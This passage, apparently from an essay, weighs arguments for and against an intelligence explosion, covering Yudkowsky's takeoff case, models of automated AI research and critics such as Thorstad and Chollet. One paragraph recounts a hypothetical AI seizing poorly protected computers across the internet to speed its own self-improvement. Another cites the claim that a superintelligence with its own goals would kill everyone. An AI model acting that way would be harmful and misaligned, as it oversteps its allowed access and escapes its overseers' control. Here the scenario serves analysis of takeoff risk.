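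He also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's supply. Suppose a mutation let the brain do the same work on slightly less energy. If extra thinking were of little use, natural selection would favour a smaller brain, and the saved energy would go elsewhere, perhaps to the immune system. Hominid brains grew instead, so better designs must have made additional brain tissue more useful, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light. In AI, better programs might likewise make it more worthwhile to add hardware, and vice versa.

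This is decent evidence against one version of the fizzle, in which every step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. It is much weaker evidence for an explosion, and Yudkowsky himself raises several reasons why:

- Selection for intelligence probably became stronger over the period. If so, a steady pace could hide increasing difficulty.
- On planets where evolution never got as far as intelligence, nobody is there to notice, so we would see a successful history however unlikely it was.
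- Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, which suggests that the pressure for larger brains had faded.
- The difficulty that evolution faces in improving brains is almost certainly different from the difficulty that engineers face in improving AI.

The record also ends at the human level, but an explosion requires the returns to hold up beyond that level.

### The objection from culture

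Perhaps individual people are not much more intelligent than chimpanzees. People also far outnumber chimpanzees and have language, which lets each generation keep what the last one learned. Over thousands of years, that knowledge accumulated until people could build nuclear weapons. In that case, most of the gap between the species comes from crossing a threshold that can be crossed only once, and a machine better designed than a person would not get the same gain again.

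The first of Yudkowsky's two replies is that culture depends on individual intelligence. If chimpanzees could pass skills directly from brain to brain, he says, they would probably still not understand linear algebra, even in a million years. This dependence makes it hard to separate the contributions of brains and culture, but it doesn't show that brains contributed most.

The other is that people may be only just past the threshold. They share knowledge through speech and writing, which are slow and lose much of it. AI systems might copy whole skills to one another, like "thousands of mutually telepathic Einsteins".

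But he concedes that the first bit of sharing could matter more than all the rest. Even if a thousand people who share 1% of what they learn would outdo a hundred million who share nothing, a thousand who share everything might not outdo a hundred million who share 1%. He replies that the printing press only made sharing more efficient, yet seems to have brought larger returns than speech or writing.

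He also considers another possible threshold: any mind that is general enough can think about anything thinkable, and people have already reached that point. He finds this less convincing, because many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. He concludes that our ancestors probably crossed some one-time thresholds, but that it would be surprising if a species as young as ours had already crossed all the big ones. This is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the next threshold is close enough for a seed AI to reach, and the objection weakens the evidence from chimpanzees even if there are later thresholds.

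### The advantages of being software

The physicist David Deutsch has asked why AI should be so important when there are already billions of general intelligences on Earth. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* replies that software has advantages even if its thinking is no better than ours. It can run faster, and anyone with enough hardware can copy it. The copies can also share a goal, which groups of people find difficult.

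Yudkowsky thinks speed is worth more than numbers, because some discoveries have to wait for others. Nobody could have invented the transistor before somebody had discovered electricity. Neurons fire at most a couple of hundred times a second, so whatever a brain does in a second takes no more than a couple of hundred steps in sequence. By his estimate, an ordinary processor from 2013 could carry out about 100 trillion steps in a day, one after another. If people had been talking without a break for 150,000 years, a sentence every five seconds, they would have said about a trillion sentences. (A processor's step is much simpler than a sentence, as he notes.)

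He expects still more from better-designed minds. Although a company can replace one programmer with two, no number of chimpanzees could do the job. People can't redesign their own brains, which he describes elsewhere as undocumented spaghetti code, but a program could in principle read and edit every part of itself.

This last advantage depends heavily on how the AI works. In today's leading systems, most of the ability is in billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads code. Such a system can still help write a better training program, but then someone has to train the successor, which is slower than editing a line of code and uses a lot of computing power.

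The inventor Jeff Hawkins objects that intelligence comes largely from training and experience, which take time however good the software is. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* replies that a machine spread across the internet could learn from billions of experiences at once and share the results among its parts. That would help with lessons that can be learned in parallel, but much less where each experiment depends on the result of the last.

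### Unused hardware

An AI needs computers to run faster and to copy itself. A takeoff would be slow if the AI had to wait for new ones, so the argument for a sudden takeoff assumes that plenty already exist. This surplus, often called a hardware overhang, builds up when computers improve faster than people learn how to program intelligence into them. Once somebody finds the right program, it can use the whole surplus immediately.

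Yudkowsky's figures from computer chess show how much software improvements can raise performance without more computing power. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, had a rating of about 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion calculations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, was rated about 500 points higher, at 3,202, with a fifth of the computing power, 2.4 billion calculations a second.

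In 2008 he described how an overhang could start a takeoff that would otherwise stall. In his example, an AI running on a thousand processors calculates that it needs fifty years to make its planned improvements. It then breaks into poorly protected computers across the internet, or rents them, and has 10,000 times the computing power. Even if that makes it only ten times as fast, the fifty years become five. Each improvement also takes effect on far more hardware, so the AI might pass the threshold just by getting bigger, like a pile with another layer of uranium. Even *Why AI may not foom*, a 2013 critique suggesting that a rapid takeoff might be impossible, grants that an AI that hacked many computers would probably use them to make itself superintelligent.

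The size of the overhang depends on whether the hardware or the software arrives last. If the software is ready early, AI has to grow along with the hardware, and the takeoff is more gradual. If the software comes late, it can run on a large stock of fast computers that already exist. Yudkowsky expected the software to arrive last.

He also considered the opposite case, in which a large organisation runs its AI on an enormous amount of computing power from the start. This is closer to how companies now build their most capable systems. The first system able to improve itself might then already be using much of the best hardware available and have little room to expand. He replied that an AI with a lot of hardware and poor algorithms would have more to gain from better algorithms, but said he was generally uncertain about this.

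### Stalling or exploding

Yudkowsky concludes that a self-improving system would almost certainly either stall or improve explosively. For progress to be slow enough for people to follow comfortably, returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he compares to flying through a keyhole. A system in between would not stay there for long, because its improvements would keep pushing it towards explosive improvement.

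A gradual takeoff doesn't require conditions as exact as he suggests. Mathematically, steady compound growth could be 10% a year as easily as 10% an hour. His argument is stronger if the feedback grows as the AI improves, but the argument was supposed to show that it does. People would also do most of the early work of bringing the system to the threshold, at a human pace.

One part of his description of what happens next is dated. He gave predicting protein structures as an example of a superhuman achievement that an AI could manage once its self-improvement was well under way. The AI would then order custom proteins by post and use them to build molecular machines. But in 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program designed by people, largely solved the prediction problem for single proteins without any intelligence explosion. This does not refute the takeoff argument, since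 he offered proteins only as an illustration.

In 2013 Yudkowsky treated the speed of a takeoff and the goals of the resulting AI as separate questions. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, mainly argues that developers cannot choose what goals the AI systems they train will end up with, and that a superintelligence with goals of its own would kill everyone. A sudden takeoff would leave people less time to notice and respond, but the argument does not depend on one, because a machine that took twenty years to become superintelligent could also have the wrong goals.

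## The case that automated AI research would accelerate itself

In the version of the argument with the most support now, the models at an AI company do the work of its researchers, the company uses what they discover to train new models, and the new models do the research better. The models only have to improve the method for making their successors, whereas Yudkowsky's seed AI had to read and edit its own code.

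*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge a company's research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and that workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as AI's own work compressing years of progress into months or less. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote in a personal capacity (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*).

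### The research loop

AI researchers spend much of their time thinking of new ways to build or train models, writing the code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Models take over more of these tasks as they improve, and at Anthropic, by the company's own count, they already write most of the code. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) focuses mainly on the point at which AI can do all these tasks well enough to replace any research worker who could do the job remotely. But research could speed up long before then. If AI did 95% of the work and all the human researchers moved to the remaining 5%, that part would get 20 times as much human effort as before.

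Each human researcher takes years to train, but a company can train a model once and then run as many copies as its hardware allows. The copies can work around the clock. The company can also duplicate a copy that has just worked out a research plan, creating a team whose members all start with that plan.

The copies look for better software, meaning everything except the hardware: the model's design, the training method, the data and the tools around the model. Better software can bring large gains without new chips. By OpenAI's measurements, training an image-recognition system to a fixed standard took 44 times less computing power in 2019 than in 2012.

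Some of these improvements reduce the computing power needed to run a model. If a company halves that requirement, it can run twice as many copies on the same chips. Other improvements give a new model abilities that the old one lacked. Efficiency gains can also lead to new abilities, because a company that learns to train models with less computing power can use what it saves to train a larger and more capable model. Either way, the company then has a larger or better research workforce to look for further improvements.

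Eth and Davidson hold the hardware fixed to see whether software improvements alone could sustain the acceleration. They call the result a software intelligence explosion. In reality, companies would keep buying chips, which would add to any gains from software.

### How many copies the hardware could run

Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. In March 2025 Eth and Davidson estimated that the hardware used to train a leading model could probably then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second.

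The number of copies a company can run rises as training runs get bigger. Under a widely used rule that DeepMind published in 2022, a company with 100 times the computing power should make its model 10 times larger and train it on 10 times as much text. Each copy then needs 10 times as much computing power to run, so the company can run 10 times as many copies, for example 3 million instead of 300,000. Eth and Davidson expected the number to reach many millions within a few years.

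A copy is not necessarily worth one researcher, however. Chan and colleagues try to count researchers directly, using a method from Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*. They start with tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model produces:

- OpenAI has enough hardware for running models to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day.
- On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day.
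- Dividing one by the other gives 20 million researchers.

Allowing for a tenfold error either way, they get between 2 million and 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands.

This count includes the hardware that OpenAI uses to serve its customers. If the company gave a tenth of that hardware to research, the central estimate would still be 2 million. The more doubtful assumption is that an AI system as good as a top researcher would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems. Denain and colleagues also got tens of millions, but only for the narrow set of tasks that models could already do. Epoch AI, the research group that published their estimate, presented it as speculative.

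Eth and Davidson warn that the first systems able to do all the research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. A thousandfold slowdown would make 20 million AI researchers equivalent to 20,000, which is still more than any AI company employs, but it would reduce the low estimate of 2 million to 2,000, which is not. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency currently doubles about every six months, and at that rate it would take five years to make up for a thousandfold slowdown. They expect it to take less time because AI would already have sped up the research by then.

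### From Davidson's 2023 model to software alone

Tom Davidson had earlier modelled a broader transition that included hardware, in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. He measured progress in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. If a company uses 10 times the computing power and its algorithms are 10 times as efficient, its effective compute has risen a hundredfold.

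Davidson estimated how much more effective compute the full set of tasks would require. He put the time needed for this increase at about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets anyone change the inputs and rerun the model.

The forecast assumes that capabilities rise continuously with computing power and work on algorithms, as Davidson explained in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post on his draft. If the last few tasks need an idea that more computing power or work on algorithms would not produce, the forecast of three years could be much too short. The model also doesn't isolate the contribution of software, because buying more chips raises effective compute too.

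Eth and Davidson isolate this feedback loop with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of the software. The same hardware can then run two researchers, who write two papers a month between them. Whether progress speeds up depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

| Each doubling needs | Papers for the first three doublings | Months they take |
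|---|---|---|
| 3 times as many papers as the last | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| 2 times as many | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 1.5 times as many | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Improvements get harder to find in every row. The workforce doubles each time, so progress accelerates if the number of papers grows by less than a factor of two. In the bottom row, the model reaches infinity after eight months, a result Eth and Davidson don't take literally.

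Outside the toy model, they use the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. They conclude from past progress in software that r is probably above 1, but acknowledge that shortages of computing power for experiments, or the months needed to train each model, could still hold the process back.

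Even a feedback loop that slows down could matter. If software is doubling every month when AI takes over all the research, and r is only 0.7, the first five doublings take about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software is then 32 times better after ten months, which Eth and Davidson think is roughly comparable to a year of current progress from software and hardware together. Progress would keep slowing after that, but these gains would have come on top of systems that could already do all the research. Much of this depends on the one-month doubling time, which they chose mainly for illustration.

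### How fast and how far

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) give a central estimate of 1.2 for r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. Their range of 0.4 to 3.6 includes both progress that soon fizzles out and very sharp acceleration. Eth and Davidson calculate that at r = 3, each software doubling takes 63% as long as the one before.

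The size of the gain depends on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Forethought, where Davidson works, estimates the room for improvement on fixed hardware at about 13 orders of magnitude, or a factor of ten trillion. In recent years, each thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced an advance about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that relationship held, software alone could produce roughly four more such advances.

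Nobody has measured this limit. For Davidson and Houlden's paper, one author interviewed people about how far efficiency might rise above the human brain's, then had others review the guesses. In reply to a reader, the same author agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in their simulations, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. It would presumably also put more on a limit close to the starting point, which would end the explosion soon after it began.

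### Loops through chips and factories

The research loop could extend beyond software, with AI designing better chips and, with robots, building more of them. Forethought expects these hardware loops to start later and run more slowly than the software loop, but to be more likely to accelerate.

| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that this loop accelerates alone | Chance with the loops above it | Further room for improvement |
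|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 50% | 10¹³ |
| Chip technology | Many months to bring new chips into production and build up a stock | 65% | 75% | 10⁶ |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 90% | 10⁵ |

These percentages are the authors' judgements. They apply once AI has automated the work in the loop, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. (Capturing all the sun's energy from space would add another nine orders of magnitude to the last row, though that is presumably some way off.)

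Forethought expects AI to automate software work first because it is entirely digital and AI companies have data on their own workflows. Chip design is digital too, but specialists often pass their skills on by apprenticeship, and engineers have to test the results in the physical world. Chip production also needs robots that can do everything from mining the raw materials to running the factory.

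The argument for acceleration is simplest for production. If robots can build robots and factories, doubling the number of robots doubles what they can build, as long as raw materials don't run short. If the robots also improve their own design, output more than doubles. No comparable argument shows that twice as many AI researchers will find twice as many improvements.

An explosion driven by software alone would be the fastest kind, but also the least certain. If software alone were not enough, an explosion could still come through chips, although it would take longer and give people more warning. The objection that chip factories take years to build does not address the argument about software.

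### Chan and colleagues' estimate

Chan and colleagues also calculate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. They write the growth of software quality, A, as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the amount of research work. A higher λ means that extra researchers speed things up more, and a higher β means that improvements get harder to find more quickly. If AI does all the research, they assume that E rises in proportion to A. The equation becomes

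dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. This is the curve from the start of the report, with p = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, which is the same as r being above 1, since r is λ/β.

They set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, the averages of earlier estimates from three areas of AI research. That makes p equal to 1.39, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, which is about the current pace, progress is ten times as fast as today after roughly 17 months.

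This is cautious in one respect, because it starts from the current pace. A company that had just added millions of AI researchers to its few thousand human ones would presumably start faster. By the time of the tenfold speed-up, software has improved roughly 360-fold, or about 8.5 doublings, which is tiny compared with Forethought's 13 orders of magnitude. The limit would prevent the speed-up only if it were far closer than Forethought thinks, although r could fall below 1 well before software reached the limit.

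Other assumptions in the calculation favor a faster speed-up. It leaves out shortages of computing power and data, and it keeps r constant. The λ value of 1.40 is also strange, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, yet Chan and colleagues say that extra researchers tend to duplicate one another's work. Halving both λ and β leaves r unchanged, but the tenfold speed-up then takes about 32 months instead of 17. With their figures, the equation also reaches infinity less than two months after the tenfold point. They say that physical constraints rule this out, and that economists have tested such models only against growth of a few percent a year.

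They are also unsure what A should measure. The number of copies a company can run depends on the cost of running a model, but existing estimates of r use the cost of training one. When training gets cheaper, the company can make a more capable model, and nobody knows how many extra researchers the added capability is worth. It may be worth more than the equation implies, because even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

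Estimates of r from historical data could be too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly during the same years, so some of the progress that researchers attribute to better software may have depended on additional computing power, which would make r look too high. Most estimates also omit improvements made after the main training run, which would make r look too low. Chan and colleagues conclude that the pathway is coherent and consistent with the evidence, but they accept Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the loop still falls short.

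The paper's authors are impressive, but it should not count as independent confirmation of the earlier work, because one of them, Davidson, also wrote or co-wrote the 2023 model, both 2025 papers on software and Forethought's analysis of the three loops.

### Which of the five questions it answers

This version is much clearer about what does the improving and what gets improved. Good declined to guess how his machine would design better machines. Here a company's AI workforce improves its software, and you could in principle inspect each step: which tasks the models do, how many copies run, which changes they propose and how much those changes help.

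This argument also better explains where new ability comes from, though incompletely. The copies try many changes and run experiments to find which ones work. AI research suits this approach because a computer can often check the results, for example by measuring whether a new training method reaches the same score with less computing power. Chan and colleagues note that other fields, such as biology, may have to rely on slower and noisier feedback from the real world.

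But experiments can only help researchers choose among ideas that someone has already had. According to *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a 2026 essay on automation inside AI companies, current models often fail altogether at coming up with interesting hypotheses and research agendas. In a 2026 paper for the RAND Corporation, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues likewise found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

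The essay suggests that this may not matter much at first, because a brilliant human researcher could use many automated assistants to test far more ideas. A hypothetical company might have 1,000 research staff, with 800 looking for gains within the current approach and 200 looking for new approaches. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that efficiency gains at a single company are about fourfold a year. If gains rose in proportion to the number of researchers, ten times as many researchers would make that fortyfold.

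The essay treats this as unlikely, since people may already have found most of the practical gains, and also considers gains of eightfold and 4.8-fold. Because gains compound, doubling the pace would actually turn fourfold into sixteenfold. The 200 looking for new approaches are harder to assess. They could test ideas much faster, but some ideas may need data from the physical world that no automated researcher can collect. Someone also has to decide which experiments get the computing power, and the essay describes this as office politics, which is much harder to automate than coding.

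This version of the argument gives a way to estimate the strength of the feedback, r, from data, and sets a threshold at r = 1. Solomonoff assumed a value for the strength, and Chalmers assumed proportionality. The available estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold.

Proponents also describe what could stop the process. Besides diminishing returns, Chan and colleagues list shortages of computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and work that takes time, such as long training runs. They find the evidence on computing power mixed, and they have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow the process. To estimate r properly, researchers would need to know how companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report this breakdown.

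## The case that the singularity is an unspecified leap

Critics of the singularity tend to say that the argument for it skips something, and rarely claim to have proved it impossible. Some want a reason to think that current progress leads anywhere near superintelligence. Others want evidence that growth would keep speeding up, or a clear idea of what would do the improving. A few conclude that believers are relying on faith.

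Many critics have also skipped parts of the argument. In 2012, Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his paper. He counted about seven as wholeheartedly sceptical, and only three of those dealt with his premises in detail. The best objections are more specific, and several apply to automated research as well as to Good's machine.

### Early success as a first step

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus accused AI researchers of a "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. These researchers imagined a continuous path from the first AI programs to the final goal, so they counted even trivial improvements as progress along it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes both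 brothers and finds the same habit in later announcements, such as IBM's presentation of its Watson system as a first step into a new era of computing.

A monkey that climbs a tree to reach the moon gets a few metres closer, but its method stops working at the top. Progress so far is therefore poor evidence that the goal is within reach, unless there is some reason to think the method will keep working. In 2012 Dreyfus applied this objection to the singularity. He argued that people who talk of first steps assume that the last step will succeed, when there may be a serious obstacle ahead that nobody has noticed. He thought that the unexpected obstacle in AI had always been common sense.

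In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) answered Dreyfus's earlier work by pointing out that failing to imagine a method does not show that there is none. This is a good reply to anyone who says AI is impossible, but it doesn't support the claim that the path from the current method is continuous, because the unknown method may be unrelated to it.

Chalmers avoids the fallacy because he argues mainly that people could eventually simulate a brain, and doesn't start from early successes. In 2012 he guessed that they would be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allowed another century for the rest of the brain's structure, and another after that for the body and its surroundings. The existence of brains is good evidence that human-level intelligence is physically possible, but not that present methods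 lead to it.

A narrower form of Dreyfus's charge applies to automated research. He objected to forecasts based on programs that could do very little. Models that write most of an AI company's code are much closer to automating research, but they may not lead to models that can identify which experiments are worth running. Davidson's 2023 forecast assumed the kind of continuous path that Dreyfus questioned, though the steps along it are now close enough together for people to check whether models are still progressing.

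### Growth that has to last

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) challenges the claim that AI systems will improve themselves until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow fast enough for long enough to get that far. He sets aside weaker economic claims, which he thinks deserve serious consideration.

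Even exponential growth may be too slow to produce a sudden leap. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes nearly 350 years, and if intelligence doubled every two years, the same increase would take twenty years. The usual model of an intelligence explosion therefore assumes growth fast enough to reach infinity in finite time.

Curves of this kind have misled forecasters before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted one to the world's population, and it reached infinity in 2026. The actual population in 2026 is about eight billion. Proponents of the singularity have to explain why growth would continue through many orders of magnitude, however fast it starts.

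Thorstad gives five grounds for doubt, beginning with the burden of proof. A claim this implausible, he says, needs much stronger support than the fact that nothing rules it out. How implausible it is depends on the version. A machine as far above people in intelligence as people are above mice is a much bolder prediction than Chan and colleagues' tenfold speed-up, which needs software to double about 8.5 times. Even if the probability is low, the subject is worth studying. Chalmers thinks that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it.

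Good ideas also get harder to find, as they have in medicine, farming and chip design. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where you catch the easy fish first and the ones left are deeper and shrewder. Better researchers would still face this difficulty, because it comes from the ideas that remain.

The objection that discoveries get harder to find is right, but in automated research each discovery would also increase the number of AI researchers. The rate of discovery could rise despite the growing difficulty if the number of researchers grew fast enough. Eth and Davidson's model has this structure, so the objection doesn't refute the model without a figure for how quickly the difficulty rises.

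The third ground is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a program's running time disappears, the remaining tenth still limits it to ten times its old speed. Thorstad first says that one bottleneck is enough to slow growth, but in his summary he makes the much stronger claim that one is enough to halt an intelligence explosion. A company whose research sped up tenfold before hitting a limit would already have compressed years of progress into months, which is how Chan and colleagues define an explosion. The objection applies fully to automated research, but its strength depends on which inputs stay scarce and how soon they run short.

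Physical limits threaten the loops mainly by constraining hardware. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if too much energy passes through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Eth and Davidson hold the hardware fixed, so their software loop could run on existing chips until the software could not be improved further. Thorstad raises the possibility that algorithms are already close to their best achievable performance, but he gives no estimate. Forethought does give an estimate, ten trillionfold, though it relies on guesses.

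Intelligence may grow more slowly than the resources that produce it. In a 2022 survey that Thorstad cites, Thompson and colleagues found that performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modeling of underground oil reservoirs rose only linearly while computing power rose exponentially. Thorstad adds that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

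But growth that is linear on one scale can be exponential on another. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score ten times as much. If a program gains 400 points a decade, its rating rises in a straight line, but the ratio of its expected score to that of an unchanged opponent grows tenfold each decade. Neither scale is obviously the right measure of chess ability, so Thorstad can reasonably ask proponents which notion of intelligence they mean.

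Those who expect automated research to take off can answer this objection better than I. J. Good could, because they need to measure how much faster research goes, not how intelligent the models are. More efficient software lets a company run more copies of its models, so the research workforce can double even if no copy becomes more intelligent.

### Turing, teachers and Moore's law

Thorstad then argues that Chalmers and Bostrom do not overcome these doubts. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas or run short of resources. Sceptics can accept that design ability had large returns in Turing's day and still expect those returns to fall.

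He also points out that the example is about the ability to design, while the thesis is about intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh made a related objection in 2017, that people confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at it. A chess program can beat every living player without being able to write a better chess program. Good avoids this problem by definition, because his machine surpasses people at designing machines too. The objection does apply to anyone who infers from a model's high scores on other tasks that it will be good at improving models. The gap is smaller in automated research, where the task is to improve models, but it remains because a model could be excellent at writing training code and bad at thinking of new training methods.

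Chalmers had already identified the weak point. In 2012 he wrote that the success of his arguments might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on it. He also passed on a parody of Good's argument by a teacher in an audience at Berkeley:

1. A superteacher is someone people have taught to surpass every existing teacher.
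2. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching.
3. So a superteacher could teach even better teachers.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion.

Few people would accept this conclusion, although the argument has the same form as Good's. Chalmers suggests several places where it may fail. Ordinary teacher training may never produce a superteacher. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. And the limits of the human brain may lead to diminishing returns. Anyone defending Good's argument has to show that software differs from teaching in these respects. Proponents of automated research can point to some real differences, such as that a company can copy its best model and that a successor can be larger than the model that helped to design it.

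The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised the possibility of diminishing returns, and Chalmers replied that his own argument requires every gain to be at least a fixed size. That reply leaves open whether the gains would be that large.

His more interesting reply is that speed and numbers might be enough even if algorithms were close to their limit. He imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project. But the project also had to build enormous plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking could not have finished those in a second.

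Bostrom's argument depends on AI staying easy to improve, and he gave five reasons to expect this. Thorstad finds three plausible but too weak. Developers might simplify the first emulated brain, give a system much more to read, or run it on more hardware, but each could bring large gains without leading to superintelligence. Humanity already has the contents of the Library of Congress, for example, but has gained only limited abilities from them. The other two reasons are that one clever insight might produce superintelligence, and that general reasoning might suddenly become the main source of improvement. Thorstad considers these little more than restatements of the original hope.

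Thorstad also criticises Bostrom's use of Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Bostrom supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months while its designers' effort stays constant. If so, the same effort produces gains proportional to the capacity already reached. Once the system supplies the effort itself, the elasticity is 2 and growth goes to infinity. Thorstad replies that the research effort needed for each doubling of chip capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

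This correction weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to. With a doubling every two years, capacity grew about three-million-fold in the same period. Eighteen is roughly three million to the power of 0.2, so the correction lowers Bostrom's elasticity from 2 to about 1.8, still well above 1. Thorstad's case therefore depends on his other correction, that intelligence has not grown in step with the number of transistors. Even if Moore's law has held, the feedback is weak if a millionfold increase in transistors makes a machine only slightly better at designing chips.

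### Intelligence outside the machine

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2017 that there is no such thing as general intelligence. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, by the blogger Florent Crivello, quotes his summary, in which a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Chollet places human intelligence mostly in civilisation, not in brains, and says the environment is what currently limits it. If this is right, improving a machine's algorithms is like improving the brain alone, and the rest of the system will soon hold the machine back.

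In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) similarly distinguish an individual's intelligence from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for instance by using technology. They observe that human intelligence hasn't changed much, which suggests that most of the growth in human power has come from something else.

Chollet also cites science as an existing example of self-improvement. Scientists use the instruments and methods of earlier science to do more science, yet scientific progress has not become explosive. According to Mind Matters (2018), he expects human intelligence to keep increasing as civilisation and AI advance, but linearly, as in other areas of science.

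The history of science shows that a system can improve itself without growing explosively. The comparison with AI is loose, though, because scientists have never been able to copy their best colleagues or redesign their own brains. The pace of progress also depends on what you count. The number of transistors on a chip, a scientific achievement of a sort, rose exponentially for half a century.

*A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) cites the rapid progress of Go-playing programs as a gain in ability that didn't need anything like a seed AI. A Go program can learn by playing against itself, so it gets results as fast as its computer can run the games. Some AI research can also be tested at the speed of a computer, but a drug trial has to wait for patients to respond to the drug.

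Chalmers had already replied to similar objections about bodies and culture. He said that if these are essential to intelligence, developers can give an AI system a body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate the whole environment. This answers the worry that machines would lack something people have. It is a weaker answer to the worry about delay, because a robot running an experiment still has to wait for the result.

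Chollet's objection is strongest against the idea of a seed AI working alone. The case for automated research is closer to his own view, because it assumes that a company with staff, computers, records and experiments makes the improvements. Proponents of automated research can also name the parts of the company's environment that might limit it, such as computing power and data.

### What the "self" is

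Salvaggio directs his question about the "self" at automated research. He attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to training on problems that a computer can check. When a model reaches the right answer, developers adjust it to produce more text like the text that led to that answer. He accepts that the gains are real and that AI research involves a lot of code. But a model can get better at work that a computer can check without getting better at everything else that self-improvement requires, such as choosing which problems to work on.

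He also expects a closed loop to converge, because the agents in a swarm are copies with the same training. He compares it to a microphone picking up its own speaker, which ends in loud noise. The comparison is apt but only partly supports him, because the noise builds up as each trip round the loop makes the sound louder, until the amplifier reaches its limit. So feedback can be strong enough to run away and still amplify the wrong thing. This also matters for r, which researchers estimate from years when people chose the direction of the research. It might be lower if the machines chose.

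Salvaggio's evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents questions from unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents could build the tools for the research, but they did not use feedback well or abandon approaches that had clearly failed. The experiment suggests that a model can be much better at engineering than at judgement, but it is weak evidence about later systems because models are changing quickly.

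Proponents can reply that the "self" can be a company rather than a model, with people choosing the problems and models doing most of the work. Self-sustaining acceleration then requires only that the number of people stays flat. This answer is clear, but it gives up the idea of a machine that improves itself unaided. If copies of a model need human choices to keep from repeating themselves, research may go no faster than people can make those choices.

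In a 2012 commentary, Igor Aleksander thought that designing a system more intelligent than people would require complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution could take quite different routes to intelligence. Aleksander's objection about self-improvement now looks weak, because developers have since trained very capable language models without understanding in detail how they work.

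### Belief in the singularity as faith

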